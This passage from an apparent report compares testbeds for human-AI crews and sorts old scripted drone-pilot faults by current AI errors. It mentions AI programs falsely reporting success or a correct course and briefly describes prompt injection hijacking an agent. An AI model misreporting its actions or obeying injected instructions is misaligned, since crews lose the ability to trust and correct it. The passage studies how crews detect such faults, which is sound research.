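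These rankings reflect the company's needs more than how well each testbed predicts real behaviour. Asiala and colleagues called interdependence probably the most important dimension, but ranked it 22nd of 23 features in their internal list of priorities. Their formula gave the lowest weight to cost and speed of development, but they raised it to the highest because they were paying for the work themselves. Without that change, *Neverwinter Nights* would have scored an average of two points higher than ASIST Dragon. Lixiao Huang, one of the report's three authors, was also the lead author of the published description of an earlier ASIST task.

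ASIST Dragon can unexpectedly start a fire to disrupt a team. It can also run online around the clock without an experimenter, so it could provide the large samples the drone studies lacked. But its AI advises three human players instead of doing a job they depend on, and the tasks that require players to work together are optional. It would therefore suit research on bad advice better than research on a failing crew member.

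On this scale, a testbed falls into the lowest band for agents if it can only use a hidden person to imitate the machine. The drone station would rank higher because it has also run with real software.

### Which scripted faults are out of date?

The hidden pilot's script imitated a program that struggled with spelling mistakes and shorthand. An analysis of the 22-team experiment concluded that the chatbots of the time were unfit to replace a teammate. That conclusion no longer holds for understanding ordinary messages. But working well with a partner is a separate skill. In the small 2026 simulation with hidden goals, a language model worked well with one kind of partner but not another.

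The old faults therefore need sorting by what they ask of people, since the original cause may have disappeared while the problem remains:

| Scripted fault | Closest current error | What the crew needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot keeps asking for information it already has | A message gets lost, or the program loses track of it | Resend it once, then check the channel |
| The pilot flies at the wrong speed or altitude | The program misreads a request and reports success | Check the instruments and point out the error |
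| The pilot leaves before the photograph is good | The program wrongly concludes that the task is finished | Check the result and send it back |
| The pilot diverts but reports the correct course | An attacker redirects the program | Compare its reports with independent data and call for help |

Of the simulated failures, the endlessly repeated question is the most dated, because a current language model would rarely need to hear a plainly worded altitude limit four times. The remedy is dated too, since repeating a message until the script lets the pilot understand it could teach people the wrong habit. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a trained neural-network controller typically gives the same output for the same input. Repeating the input won't correct such a controller,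 so somebody has to change the input or take over. A language model may answer a repeated message differently, because the earlier exchange is now part of its input, but it may also repeat the mistake.

Confident errors matter more with current AI. The old pilot didn't confirm that it had understood, so a careful crew had a reason to check. A fluent program might reply that it is climbing to 2,700 feet and then level off at 2,100. The 2026 study of consistently wrong AI assistants found that people who get no feedback may keep following a machine after repeated errors. Drone crews can get that feedback from the altimeter if they check it.

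Acting on the wrong target also remains a realistic fault. In the language-model prototype for commanding several drones, the model could pick the wrong location, and the autopilot would accept the instruction because it is valid. The drone experiments included similar faults, with wrong altitudes and early departures, but they never sent the crew to photograph the wrong place. That fault would be easy to add and would be a good test of whether the navigator and photographer check each other's information.

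The concealed diversion also matters for current AI because attackers can sometimes redirect a language-model agent by hiding instructions in text that it reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. The agent's reports may then be as unreliable as its actions. The hijacking results from the 22-team experiment are too uncertain to forecast how often crews would catch such an attack, but the task of noticing that a machine's account doesn't match the map is still relevant. One of the military experts asked for a way to see raw sensor data, which would help crews with this task.

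### Testing the machine and the crew in stages

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" for spacecraft that use AI, in which nobody trusts the systems because they have had too little testing, and this lack of trust keeps them from being tested more. Something similar may have happened at Fort Carson, where soldiers who did tasks by hand had fewer chances to learn what the autonomy could do.

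One proposed approach is to make the tests more realistic in stages. The controller is tested first in a simple simulation and then in a more detailed one. Before it flies, it also runs on the spacecraft's own processor, with real sensors and motors, and on laboratory robots that mimic a spacecraft's motion. At every stage, the controller's decisions have to affect what happens next, because a test with recorded data can't show where a bad decision leads. In flight, one program monitors the controller for signs that it is getting worse, and another blocks dangerous commands.

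This guidance is for testing machines, and Hobbs and colleagues leave methods for testing collaboration to future work. They suggest injecting sensor and motor faults but had not yet done so. Their safeguards also create new situations that a crew could misread. If a safety program overrides the pilot to avoid a collision, the photographer sees the drone turn away from the target for no apparent reason, as in the earlier anticipation error, but this time sending it back would be a mistake.

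The same gradual approach would suit crews. Researchers could give students and soldiers the same lost display and wrong-target error in a simulator, which would show what training and experience change. The soldiers could then face both faults with a real vehicle on an empty range, and later in an exercise with more at stake. An experimenter can safely blank a display during live firing, but some faults should never reach that last stage, such as secretly redirecting an armed robot to see whether its crew notices.
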